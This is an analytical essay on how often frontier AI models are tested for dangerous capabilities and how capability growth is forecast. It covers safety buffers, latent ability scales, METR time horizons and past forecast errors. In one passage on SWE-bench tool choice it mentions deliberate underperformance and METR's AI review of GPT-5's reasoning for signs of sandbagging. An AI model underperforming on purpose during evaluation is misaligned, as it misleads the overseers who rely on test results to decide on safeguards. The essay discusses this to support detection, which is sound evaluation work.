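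In its guidance *AC 25.571-1D*, the FAA tells manufacturers to test crack growth and the strength of cracked parts. The FAA (1998) also proposed that they use such tests, along with analyses, to schedule the first inspection. Engineers then add a margin. The AFGROW design handbook section *Required Periods Of Safe Damage Growth* requires a damaged structure to last longer than the planned inspection interval, because cracks may grow differently in service than in the laboratory.

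The FAA does not let manufacturers rely on inspections alone where many small cracks could together weaken a structure even if each is hard to find. Manufacturers must also show that such damage is unlikely within the period for which the airplane is approved to fly. For landing gear, where designing for slow crack growth may be impractical, a manufacturer can instead set a safe life, a fixed amount of use after which the airline replaces the part even if nobody has found a crack.

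AI developers do not have a comparable growth law. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year since 2018. It multiplied yearly growth factors of 4.2 for computing power, 2.8 for better methods and 3 for improvements made after training, and called the last figure an informal estimate. At that rate, a sixfold safety buffer lasts six months, compared with 9.8 months at the ninefold rate used above. Even with a precise rate, developers would not know how much effective compute a model needs before it acquires a particular dangerous skill.

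Precursor skills could serve as the detectable crack, but Howe's experiments on small language models are the closest equivalent to laboratory crack tests. Even if researchers measured the gap between a precursor skill and a dangerous capability in one generation of large models, it might not hold for the next, which may use different methods.

A developer could still borrow the idea of a safe life by putting safeguards in place once training passed a fixed amount of effective compute, whatever the tests found. If the limit is too low, the developer pays for safeguards on harmless models.

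### How much warning a shorter interval can add

If the alarm is set at the capability threshold, weekly tests would cut the average delay to half a week, but no testing schedule can give warning before a system crosses the threshold.

With an early alarm, each month cut from the interval between tests adds a month to the guaranteed lead time, up to the time it takes to cross the buffer. At 35-fold growth, crossing a sixfold buffer takes about six months, so testing every six months guarantees no lead time. Testing every three months guarantees three months and testing monthly guarantees five, minus the time each test takes, but no schedule can guarantee seven.

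The Navy's rule allows the last inspection to fall on the day the structure would collapse, which is acceptable only if the structure can be repaired immediately. AI safeguards take months, so for AI the rule must require all the tests to happen before work on the safeguards has to begin. Suppose a precursor appears 12 months before the dangerous ability and the safeguards take six months. If each round of tests detects the precursor 80% of the time, and the developer accepts a 1% chance of missing it, the developer needs three rounds in the first six months, or one every two months.

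### When one model spans the gap

Repeating a test, even daily, will change the result only when there is a new model or when testers find a better way to use the old one. Suppose a developer trains a new model every six months. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, each model has three times as much as the last, so at least one will land inside a sixfold buffer between the alarm level and the threshold. If growth speeds up to 81-fold a year, each step is ninefold. Assuming that models are equally likely to fall anywhere relative to the threshold, there is then about an 18% chance that one model falls short of the alarm level and the next is already past the threshold. Running more tests between the two models does not reduce this chance.

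Smaller increases in computing power between models would help. Bova and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring developers to scale up gradually if tests have underestimated earlier models and new ones may be close to a dangerous capability threshold. They expect competition to push developers toward larger and faster increases instead.

Developers can also test a model during training, using the copies they regularly save, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint is a small step beyond the last. Suppose a 90-day training run uses computing power at a steady rate and ends exactly at the threshold. The model enters a sixfold buffer on day 15, so weekly tests would detect this by day 22, with 68 days left. Without those tests, the developer might learn of the danger only after training had finished. The developer still gets only weeks of warning, which helps mainly if they are willing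 to stop the run.

Anthropic's 2024 policy included a rule of this kind. Once one model needed the stricter security standard, the company would monitor later models during pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. If a new model became as capable as the earlier one, the company would pause training until the security was ready. The comparison used effective compute, a graded measure that Anthropic planned to track on material such as coding and science.

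Directly testing pretraining checkpoints for dangerous skills is harder. The same policy required that a model get at least basic training in following instructions and using tools before a full assessment, and doing this for every checkpoint would be a lot of work.

### Where the delays come from

The Navy's formula assumes that an inspector who overlooks a bolt in March has a fresh chance of noticing it in August. AI testers often don't get one, because without the tools to draw out an ability, they will probably miss it in every round until they find better tools.

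The model by Bova and colleagues is closer to this situation. It estimates danger as the highest level that any test has detected so far. Results carry over from one system to the next, so a test that missed an ability will keep missing it. Only new tests, or existing tests aimed at levels that AI systems have just reached, add information. In the model, running the same tests more often therefore makes no difference, and delays come from gaps in the set of tests.

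An earlier section gave the formula for tests that are equally sensitive at every level. In the general version, the sensitivity *r*(*u*) can differ from one level *u* to another. The chance of having detected that AI systems crossed the threshold *T* by the time they reach level *y* is

*P* = 1 − exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *T* to *y*

The integral adds up the sensitivity of the tests between the threshold and the current level. Tests below the threshold do not help detect the crossing, and tests far above it help only once AI systems get that far. The table shows the effect on a scale from 0 to 10 if ability rises by one level per time step. "Strong" tests are 20 times as sensitive as weak ones.

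| Where the strong tests are | Threshold | Average delay, if detected | Chance of missing the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every level | 5 | 0.5 steps | almost none |
| Only below level 6 | 5 | just under 0.5 steps | about 10% |
| Only above level 6 | 5 | about 1.4 steps | almost none |
| Only below level 6 | well above 6 | about 1 step | over 80% |

The last row describes a developer with good tests for today's models but few for the dangerous level. Even if it ran those tests every week, it would probably still miss the crossing.

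A developer that tests only near the current frontier usually underestimates current ability, so it aims its next tests too low, and the errors build up. Testing only at the threshold would also be a mistake, because nobody would see AI systems approaching it. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between the frontier and higher levels. They also warn against starting late, because testers then have less time to build the tests and know less about where to aim them.

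In another of their simulations, developers invest heavily in tests at first and then cut back under competitive pressure. The estimate of danger becomes more accurate for a while, then badly wrong just past the threshold. A good testing record with earlier AI systems could therefore be misleading. The numbers in all these simulations are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues say that real tests are unlikely to meet the model's assumptions. Developers can use the model to see how a testing program can fail, but not to predict how many months late an alarm will be.

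### From fixed intervals to judgment

Companies' testing schedules have become less frequent or less fixed since 2023. Anthropic at first promised to test every three months, alongside its fourfold rule. It later disclosed that it had finished its last round under that policy three days late, and said the delay had let its teams draw out the model's abilities better. Some of the tests still lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

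In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval to six months, saying the shorter one had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. A full assessment would begin once a model's effective compute had risen fourfold or six months of improvements to existing models had accumulated. Anthropic aimed to finish each assessment within about a month, so up to about seven months could pass between results.

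Testing less often to allow more careful tests makes sense if hurried tests keep making the same mistakes. For example, two quick rounds in six months might each have a 60% chance of detecting an ability, while one thorough round has a 90% chance. If the quick rounds miss independently, both miss the ability 16% of the time, compared with 10% for the thorough round. If they share the same weakness, both miss it 40% of the time. But the first quick round can give a warning three months earlier. In three months, effective compute grows 1.7-fold at the ninefold yearly rate and 2.4-fold at the 35-fold rate. The longer interval is therefore worthwhile only if the extra care reveals more ability than models gain in the meantime.

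*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the research organization GovAI, describes how Anthropic's rewritten policy of February 2026 introduced Risk Reports every three to six months. These reports cover test results, safeguards and the overall level of risk, and are due regardless of when models are released. Anthropic also promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. In July 2026, to make thorough work easier, it allowed the regular reports to describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. The information in one report may therefore be seven months old by the time the next is due.

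Google DeepMind has dropped the fixed testing intervals in its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024). Under the April 2026 version, Google fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it. It repeats the full assessment for later versions only if they have become materially more capable in a way that could undermine its case that the risk is acceptable. To check for this, staff run general benchmarks, and sometimes quick versions of the safety tests, on checkpoints after each round of later training.

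This makes sense for the same reason that airlines schedule many inspections by the number of flights, since an airplane in storage builds up little fatigue. It also reduces the conflict between testing often and testing thoroughly, because cheap automated tests can run often and show when an expensive one is needed. Some tests can't run often, such as laboratory trials that take so long that newer models come out before they finish.

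But the cheap tests could miss a large improvement in one dangerous skill if the model's general scores hardly moved, and staff might then see no need for a full assessment. The new rule is also harder for outsiders to check. Google says it "may" test more often if progress makes its safety buffer inadequate, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticizes this kind of wording across the industry because outsiders cannot predict what a company will do. Anthropic's three-day delay breached its policy because the policy had set a date, whereas Google could decide that an improvement is not material and skip a full assessment without missing a deadline.

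## What a common capability scale adds to forecasting

Early alarms, precursor tests and frequent testing all depend on knowing distances, such as the width of a buffer or the gap between one skill and the next. Pass-fail results don't provide these distances, and neither do percentages on separate benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The newsletter Understanding AI notes that Humanity's Last Exam is clearly harder than MMLU, an older benchmark, but that it is difficult to say how much harder. A latent scale is meant to measure such differences by placing every model and every task on one line.

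### Putting models and tasks on one line

The usual method is item response theory, which psychologists have long used to measure human abilities. It gives each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *b*, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the gap between them. In the simplest version, called the Rasch model, this chance is

*P* = exp(*θ* − *b*) / (1 + exp(*θ* − *b*))

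Item response theory treats the log-odds that a model succeeds at a task as *θ* − *b*, the model's ability minus the task's difficulty. An earlier section used these log-odds to project a series of scores. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. If its ability is one unit higher, it succeeds 73% of the time, and if two units higher, 88%.

Nobody observes a system's ability or a task's difficulty directly, so a computer program estimates them all together, adjusting the values until the predicted chances of success match the recorded successes and failures as closely as possible. Every task can therefore be pass-fail, because the graded measure comes from combining results across tasks.

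Suppose a developer tests model A on 100 tasks. A year later, model B solves nearly all of them, so the developer writes a harder set and tests model B on both. The developer tests model C only on the new set. For simplicity, all tasks within a set are equally hard, and the old set has a difficulty of 0.

| Model | Old set | New set | Ability (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, January 2024 | 62% | – | 0.5 |
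| B, January 2025 | 92% | 18% | 2.5 |
| C, January 2026 | – | 62% | 4.5 |

Model B attempted both sets of tasks, so they can be placed on the same scale. It scored 92% on the old tasks, which puts it 2.5 units above them, and 18% on the new tasks, which puts it 1.5 units below them. The new tasks are therefore 4 units harder. Models A and C got the same percentage, but on different sets, so they are 4 units apart.

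The developer can now see that ability has risen by 2 units a year. If experts place the dangerous level at 6.5, models will reach it in a year at that pace. Model C should succeed about 18% of the time on a task of difficulty 6, even though nobody has tested it on one. If the next model reaches 8.5 a year later, progress will have doubled in speed, and this comparison holds even if the developer has replaced the tasks again. Pass-fail verdicts on the same tests would give only the order of the models, as a Guttman ladder does.

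Linking the two task sets also introduces error. With 100 tasks in each set, chance alone leaves model C's position uncertain by about one unit either way, or six months of progress. Most of that error comes from model B's two scores, because only model B was tested on both sets. Testing more models on both would reduce the error. If no model had been tested on both, the developer could not have linked the sets.

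### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied this idea to existing test results. Their method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organization Epoch AI keeps up to date. They use each benchmark's average score, because results on individual questions are often unavailable, and add a slope to the formula:

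score = *σ*(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*x*))

Here *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is large when the benchmark's questions are about equally hard. Scores on such a benchmark rise steeply over a narrow range of ability.

The data were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, since such models do little to help place the benchmarks on a common scale. They set the scale's zero at the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65.

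The leading models' scores rose roughly linearly, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). The scores were estimated without release dates or training compute, so the method did not impose this linear trend. The index can also be used to express gaps between companies in time. The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another, or about four months of progress.

Forecasters can also use a scale like this to estimate how long a safety buffer lasts. Within three families of Llama models, each trained with one set of methods, Ho and colleagues found that ability rose by an average of 0.168 units for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute. A sixfold buffer in effective compute is then 0.30 units wide (0.168 × ln 6), and the frontier crosses it in six or seven months. The slopes for individual families range from 0.12 to 0.20, which puts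 the estimate between five and eight months.

### Time horizons

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people to complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, took a person a few seconds. One of the longer ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, took eight hours. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers recorded success or failure. If a task had a continuous score, they counted an attempt as a success when it reached a level that represented human performance.

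They then fitted this curve for each model:

*P* = *σ*(*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*))

In this formula *t* is the time a person needs and *β* is the steepness of the curve. The time horizon *h* is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. This is close to item response theory, except that human working time fixes each task's difficulty before any model attempts it. A model with a two-hour horizon and a typical slope succeeds on about 77% of half-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour ones. (The horizon does not measure how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do much faster than people.)

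The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months over the whole period.

Measuring tasks by how long they take humans also lets testers replace them, since each new task has its own position on the scale. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and revising 53. The doubling time since 2019 stayed the same, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 dropped by 57% and GPT-5's rose by 55%, though neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. For a developer three doublings short of a threshold, the revision alone would move the forecast crossing date forward by more than three months.

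### A threshold defined by a rate

Some thresholds make sense only on a scale. For example, an observed or expected doubling in the pace of progress can meet Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. The company's July 2026 policy calls this "dramatic acceleration". Progress must be both twice as fast as the company would otherwise expect and twice as fast as the best pace it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. If the cause is automation, rather than more staff or computing power, the trend seems likely to speed up further.

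A pass-fail result on a single task can't show how fast AI capabilities are improving or whether that rate is changing. If a model runs a whole research project, the result shows only what it could do on one occasion. Estimating a rate takes at least two measurements, and estimating a change in the rate takes at least three, all on the same scale.

Anthropic's jump from ninefold to 81-fold growth would double the slope on a scale that rises with the logarithm of effective compute, because the logarithm of 81 is twice that of 9. On the index of Ho and colleagues, the slope would be 1.1 units a year instead of 0.55. By their conversion from index scores to time horizons, horizons would grow about 58-fold a year instead of 7.6-fold.

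Ho and colleagues tested how quickly their method would detect a sudden doubling in the pace of progress, using artificial data. With moderate noise, and if all models sped up, it detected the change within two to three months. But it also raised an alarm in 38% of trials in which nothing had changed. If there were a one-in-five chance that the pace had doubled, and the method never missed a doubling, an alarm would be right only about 40% of the time. The researchers recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further, alongside other evidence.

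On real data, their method found a break in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. That is a 1.95-fold increase, just short of the twofold criterion they had set. Epoch AI later reported a similar acceleration of 90% from the same month, and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons from October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures.

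Anthropic has its own version of the index, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from general release, reports that the slope after the break was 1.86 to 4.3 times the slope before it, depending on where the analysts put the break. That range runs from just below the policy's twofold criterion to more than double it.

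A slope also doesn't show what caused it, so Anthropic had to interview its researchers to find out whether AI had done the work. Anthropic adds that the measurement lags, because the rise up to a new model reflects whatever help earlier models gave, and the new model's own help will appear only in its successors. In a July note on measuring AI research, METR (2026) likewise calls acceleration in capabilities a lagging metric. A company that waits to see a doubling on such a scale will learn of it late, so the word "expect" in Anthropic's definition is important.

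### Whether the units mean anything

A doubled rate of progress means something only if a unit at the top of the scale is the same amount of ability as a unit at the bottom. There may be no fact about whether it is. In METR's revised estimates, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a time horizon of 60 minutes, o3 has 121 and GPT-5 has 214. The second step is larger than the first in minutes (93 against 61) but smaller in doublings (0.82 against 1.01), and the data don't show which unit measures ability.

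The Epoch index has an arbitrary zero and unit, but these don't matter here because they cancel when one slope is divided by another. The spacing between index scores is a bigger problem, because it depends largely on the assumption that benchmark scores follow a logistic curve with the same basic shape for every benchmark. Test results are good evidence that one model is better than another, but much weaker evidence that the gap between two early models equals the gap between two recent ones, because a different S-shaped curve could fit similar data and stretch one end of the scale.

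New benchmarks can also distort the spacing on the scale. Suppose ability rises by one unit a year, and a new benchmark has a true slope of 2, so that scores on it climb from 27% to 73% in that year. If the fitted slope is 1 instead, the same climb counts as two units, and steady progress appears to have doubled in speed. The fit can correct this if many models have been tested on both the new benchmark and older ones, but few frontier models have been.

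The acceleration of 2024 roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. If benchmark designers turned to the kinds of problems these models are good at, some of the measured acceleration may have come from the change in tests. Epoch's index and METR's time horizons could then both show an acceleration because they share the same error.

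The estimated horizon can depend heavily on the assumed curve. In a March note on its modeling choices, METR (2026) changed the record of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to show success on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the new record was strictly better. The few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, which raised the predicted success rate on long tasks.

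These distortions are a strong reason to distrust a claim that progress has exactly doubled, particularly when the measured ratio is 1.95 or 1.86, but a weaker reason to dismiss a rise several times larger than they could explain. They also suggest that a company with a rate-based threshold should name the scale in advance, since otherwise it can choose one after seeing the result.

### Scores without causes

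In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) argue that most latent scales do not measure capabilities. They imagine someone with no theory of heat trying to measure the temperature of a cup of tea by dipping in several tubes of unknown liquid, a piece of chocolate and two people's hands. Five of the eight indicators react, so the person records the temperature as 62.5%. Hotter tea would set off more indicators, but a different collection would give a different number, and the method doesn't show how to measure anything hotter.

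Item response theory treats the indicators in a more sophisticated way, but its critics argue that it still lacks a theory of what makes tasks hard. A difficulty of 4 means only that many models failed the task, so nobody can use it to build a task of difficulty 6. The estimates also change when researchers add or remove other models, even though a model's ability doesn't depend on which others they test.

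The criticism is most serious for dangerous capabilities. The prediction that model C would succeed 18% of the time on a task of difficulty 6 is useful only to someone who knows the task has that difficulty. If no model is allowed to attempt the task, there are no results for estimating its difficulty.

Voudouris and colleagues would start from a hypothesis about which properties make a task hard. For a cyber attack, these might be the number of flaws an attacker has to chain together, or how novel the flaws are. Testers would measure such a property in advance, vary it across harmless tasks and extrapolate from the results to dangerous ones, much as engineers estimate the strength of a material without breaking it. The researchers admit that finding properties that harmless and dangerous tasks share is the main scientific problem. They also accept that some versions of item response theory,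 which estimate difficulty from features of the task, can extrapolate in this way.

METR's time horizons partly provide such a scale, because testers can measure how long a task takes a human before they test a model on it. But length isn't the only thing that makes a task hard. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports GPT-5's results on tasks close to its horizon, which take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. If length alone made tasks hard, it would have succeeded about half the time on nearly all of them.

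A general scale can also be wrong about a particular hazard. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that used images. Horizons vary far more, and one of the main researchers behind them warned in January that they differ between fields by orders of magnitude (METR, 2026). They are similar for mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight. If both kinds of horizon doubled every seven months, visual computer use would be three to four years behind. A forecast based on the software horizon would therefore predict a danger from visual computer use years too early. In a field where models are unusually strong, relying on another field's horizon would make the warning late.

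### Whether a stable link is enough

Forecasters can reply that they only need a score that keeps the same relationship to the hazard, even if they don't know what ability really is. A fuel gauge with unevenly spaced marks is still useful to a driver who knows which mark means the tank is nearly empty. Changing the units also doesn't change the date when a model crosses the threshold, because the threshold is converted along with the models' scores. Forecasters can therefore choose the units that have made past progress easiest to extrapolate, though the choice still affects what they predict.

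Ho and colleagues tested such a link by using their index to predict METR's time horizons. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. The index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. A few benchmarks, including a well-known coding one, predicted worse than guessing the average. On this evidence, a combined score predicts performance on long software tasks more reliably than most single benchmarks do.

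Claude Mythos Preview was a harder test because it was well ahead of earlier models. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) predicted a horizon of 16 hours before METR published a measurement, using the relationship between combined scores and horizons in 19 models. Another analysis, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, estimated 87 hours. METR's estimate was at least 16 hours, which fits the first prediction but doesn't confirm it, because the estimate is only a lower limit.

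Both tests also predicted one general measure from another. To link a score to a hazard, forecasters need past cases in which models with known scores became dangerous, and there are none for a weapon that could start a pandemic. The reply is well supported for long software tasks but is still mostly an assumption for biology.

### Where the scale runs out

A graded measure becomes, in effect, a pass-fail test when a model completes every task. Suppose a model completes all 100 tasks in a set of difficulty 0. By the rule for zero failures, its true failure rate could be as high as 3%, which puts its ability at 3.5 or more. It could just as well be 5 or 50, and the result can't distinguish this model from another with the same perfect score.

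METR has reached this point. Its revised set has 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more and none takes more than 30 hours. METR measured how long people took on only five of those 31, and the other times are estimates. It has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives the 95% confidence interval for that model as 8.5 to 55 hours. At one doubling every 131 days, the two ends of that interval are almost a year of progress apart.

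When a model nears the limit of what the tasks can measure, small decisions have large effects on its estimated horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on all the tasks but 7 hours 11 minutes on the private ones alone, mainly because the model did very well on a handful of public tasks. METR estimates that correcting for errors in the task lengths might lower the horizon by around 30%, but can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. A reply on METR's behalf, in the discussion of a critical post, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, conceded that the tasks could not accurately measure this model's horizon.

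Anthropic has the same problem with its index, since most of its benchmarks are below Claude Mythos Preview's level. Adding very hard benchmarks doesn't immediately help. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because hardly any model does well on them yet. If a developer used such a benchmark to mark the dangerous level, the danger would look further away than it was.

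Calibrating longer tasks takes a lot of skilled work. Thirty tasks of 100 hours each, with three people attempting every one, would take 9,000 hours, more than three times what the original study used. The reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* suggested less labor-intensive methods, such as AI judges of difficulty, but many of these would not produce a figure in human hours. According to the reply, METR might be able to tell whether AI made people ten times as productive, but not whether a model's time horizon was longer than 200 hours.

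One such alternative is the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and an AI system would improve something by the same amount. It keeps continuous scores because, according to METR, pass-fail scoring "throws away information". METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. From interviews with two frequent contributors, it estimated that each 1% improvement costs about $2,500 in human labor. When METR had AI models work on the same problem, the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real ones. The horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000.

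The expenditure horizon also has a ceiling. It is the point where the curves for AI systems and people cross, so it assumes that AI systems do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. If AI systems did better on every budget, there would be no horizon. METR notes that if this were true across frontier AI research, that research would count as automated under many companies' policies. The measure would therefore stop working at about the threshold it was meant to track. METR proposes that testers then measure how much improvement each dollar of AI work buys.

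## How accurate capability forecasts have been

Graded forecasts now have a short track record, which they lacked when Barnett and Thiergart raised that objection in 2024. Forecasters have predicted broad benchmark scores fairly well a few months ahead. They have been worse at predicting when models will reach a particular level, and in most of the misses described here, the predicted date was too late.

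### Predicting strong models from weak ones

Training a whole series of models just to fit a trend is expensive. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, instead used models that other people had already trained. They collected the scores of 77 models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, and found that three underlying factors explained about 97% of the variation. The first, which was close to general ability, explained nearly 80% by itself. To predict a model's success rate *P* on some other task, they used its scores on the three factors:

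ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *α* + *β*₁*S*₁ + *β*₂*S*₂ + *β*₃*S*₃

The left side is the log-odds of success. The weights *β* measure how much each factor matters for the task, and the researchers estimated them using only weaker models.

In the main test, the researchers fitted the formula to 47 models that had used no more training compute than Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, and predicted the scores of 30 others that had used more. They tried this on four tasks from Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For the two arithmetic tasks, they had to fit the formula to still smaller models, because too many of the 47 already had near-perfect scores. The formula often predicted where scores would rise sharply, even when fitted to models that did only slightly better than chance. Predictions from training compute alone were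 much worse, because developers differ in how much ability they get from the same compute. The researchers also used models that scored well below GPT-4 to predict its scores on two collections of multi-step agent tasks.

Those stronger models already existed, and researchers who can see the results may choose a method that happens to fit them. So Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them four months later against 20 newer models. The predictions held up again, including for Llama 3.1 405B, one of the most capable open models at the time.

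Four months is a short time to test the formula, which predicts one score from others. A developer needs a new model's benchmark scores, or a guess at them, to predict what else the model can do. This could help the developer decide which models need an expensive safety test, but the formula doesn't predict dates, so it doesn't show how long the developer has to prepare.

### Forecasts with a date

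Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, added dates to capability forecasts. They fitted a straight line to the general ability of the leading models over time, then used an S-shaped curve to convert ability into a benchmark score. They measured general ability with either the first factor from Ruan and colleagues' method or ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people pick the better of two models' answers.

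To see how well this would have worked in the past, they sorted 38 models into four groups by release date, fitted each method to the earlier groups and predicted the leading models in the next. The table gives the typical error over six benchmarks, in percentage points. (It is a root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses.)

| Starting point | Direct to score | Through the general factor | Through Chatbot Arena ratings |
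|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 12.5 | 8.2 | 9.5 |
| Training compute | 11.9 | 10.5 | 19.7 |

If scores rise by 25 points a year, an error of 8.2 points is about four months of progress. But some of the test periods lasted only two months, so these figures are weak evidence of how accurate longer forecasts would be.

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues predicted benchmark scores for January 2026, including scores on SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix real bugs in open-source software. They expected 54% from models with simple tools and 87% from models with the best tools available. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored 80.9%. The benchmark's maintainers ran the same model with minimal tools and got about 74%. The forecast for the best tools was about 6 points too high, and the forecast for simple tools was about 20 points too low.

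The researchers had warned about an error like the second. They said progress might be faster than they had forecast, because they had fitted their curves mostly to models that improved through larger pretraining, and developers were just starting to train models to reason at length.

Tool choice also changed scores by more than most of the forecasting errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with the researchers' simple tools and 62% with the best public ones. Poor elicitation and deliberate underperformance lower both graded scores and pass-fail results. For this reason, METR had an AI review GPT-5's reasoning for signs that it was underperforming on purpose, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

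Pimpale and colleagues also predicted when models with good tools would reach high scores:

| Benchmark and level | Best guess | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 90% | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench (hacking exercises), 90% | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering), expert level | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

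The RE-Bench forecast came from models with less careful elicitation, so the researchers thought it might be too conservative. All the intervals stretch further on the late side than on the early side.

### What human forecasters expected

Human forecasters can consider things that a fitted curve leaves out, such as a new training method. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues published tests for dangerous capabilities along with predictions from professional forecasters, who expected models to do well on the tests between 2025 and 2029, depending on the skill. For hacking, the early end of that range looks more accurate, because Google reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the company's alert threshold for cyber attacks. This is only a rough check, since the threshold used different tests.

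Experts on biological risk made a much clearer error. In a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records. It asked them when an AI model would match a team of top virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems. Most of the experts did not expect this before 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a nonprofit that helped create the test, then found that OpenAI's o3 had apparently reached that level by April 2025.

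The experts' median estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused pandemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached this level. They recognized the danger, but their forecast of when AI would reach this level was off by about five years, even though it was only months away. The test was new, so they had no long series of published scores to extrapolate. Their error is therefore stronger evidence against relying on expert intuition than against forecasting from graded measures.

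### How far the time-horizon forecast was off

The best-known trend in AI forecasting is the growth of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Kwa and colleagues estimated that it had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter, especially those that use only recent models.

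If a forecaster assumes a doubling time *d* and the true one is *d*′, the forecast date for a threshold *k* times above the current level is wrong by

log₂(*k*) × (*d* − *d*′)

An eightfold rise takes three doublings, so the error is three times the difference between the two doubling times. For a 64-fold rise, it would be six times the difference. The next table gives the forecast for an eightfold rise under each estimate, including those from METR's January 2026 revision.

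| Models and tasks used | Doubling time | Time to an eightfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, original paper | 207 days | 20 months |
| Since 2023, old tasks | 165 days | 16 months |
| Since 2023, new tasks | 131 days | 13 months |
| Since 2024, old tasks | 109 days | 11 months |
| Since 2024, new tasks | 89 days | 9 months |

A developer that relied on the original trend would expect a model to cross the threshold seven to twelve months later than a developer that used the revised estimates for the new tasks. If its safeguards took a year to build, it would wait eight months before starting work on them. Under the 131-day estimate, a model would cross the threshold more than seven months before the safeguards were ready. Under the 89-day estimate, the safeguards would be late even if the developer started immediately.

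Replacing the tasks explains only part of this difference. On the old tasks, leaving out models from before 2024 cuts the forecast from about 19 months to 11, and switching to the new tasks cuts it by another two. The forecast therefore depends mainly on how much of the past it includes. A longer record has more models, but it also mixes periods with different rates of progress.

Later models provide a test of forecasting an eightfold increase in time horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a time horizon of about one hour on METR's revised tasks. If time horizons had doubled every seven months, models would have reached eight hours in November 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, so the forecast date was roughly nine months too late. A doubling time of 131 days would have given March 2026, but METR estimated it after most of the year had passed,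 so it doesn't count as a successful forecast. The 12-hour measurement is also uncertain because the model was near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure.

There were early signs that the trend had changed. Kwa and colleagues noticed that o3 was further above the long-run trend than chance would easily explain. Models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of 143 days, but there were too few of them to be sure. The confidence interval of 166 to 240 days was based on a single long-run trend, so it did not account for the possibility that the trend had changed.

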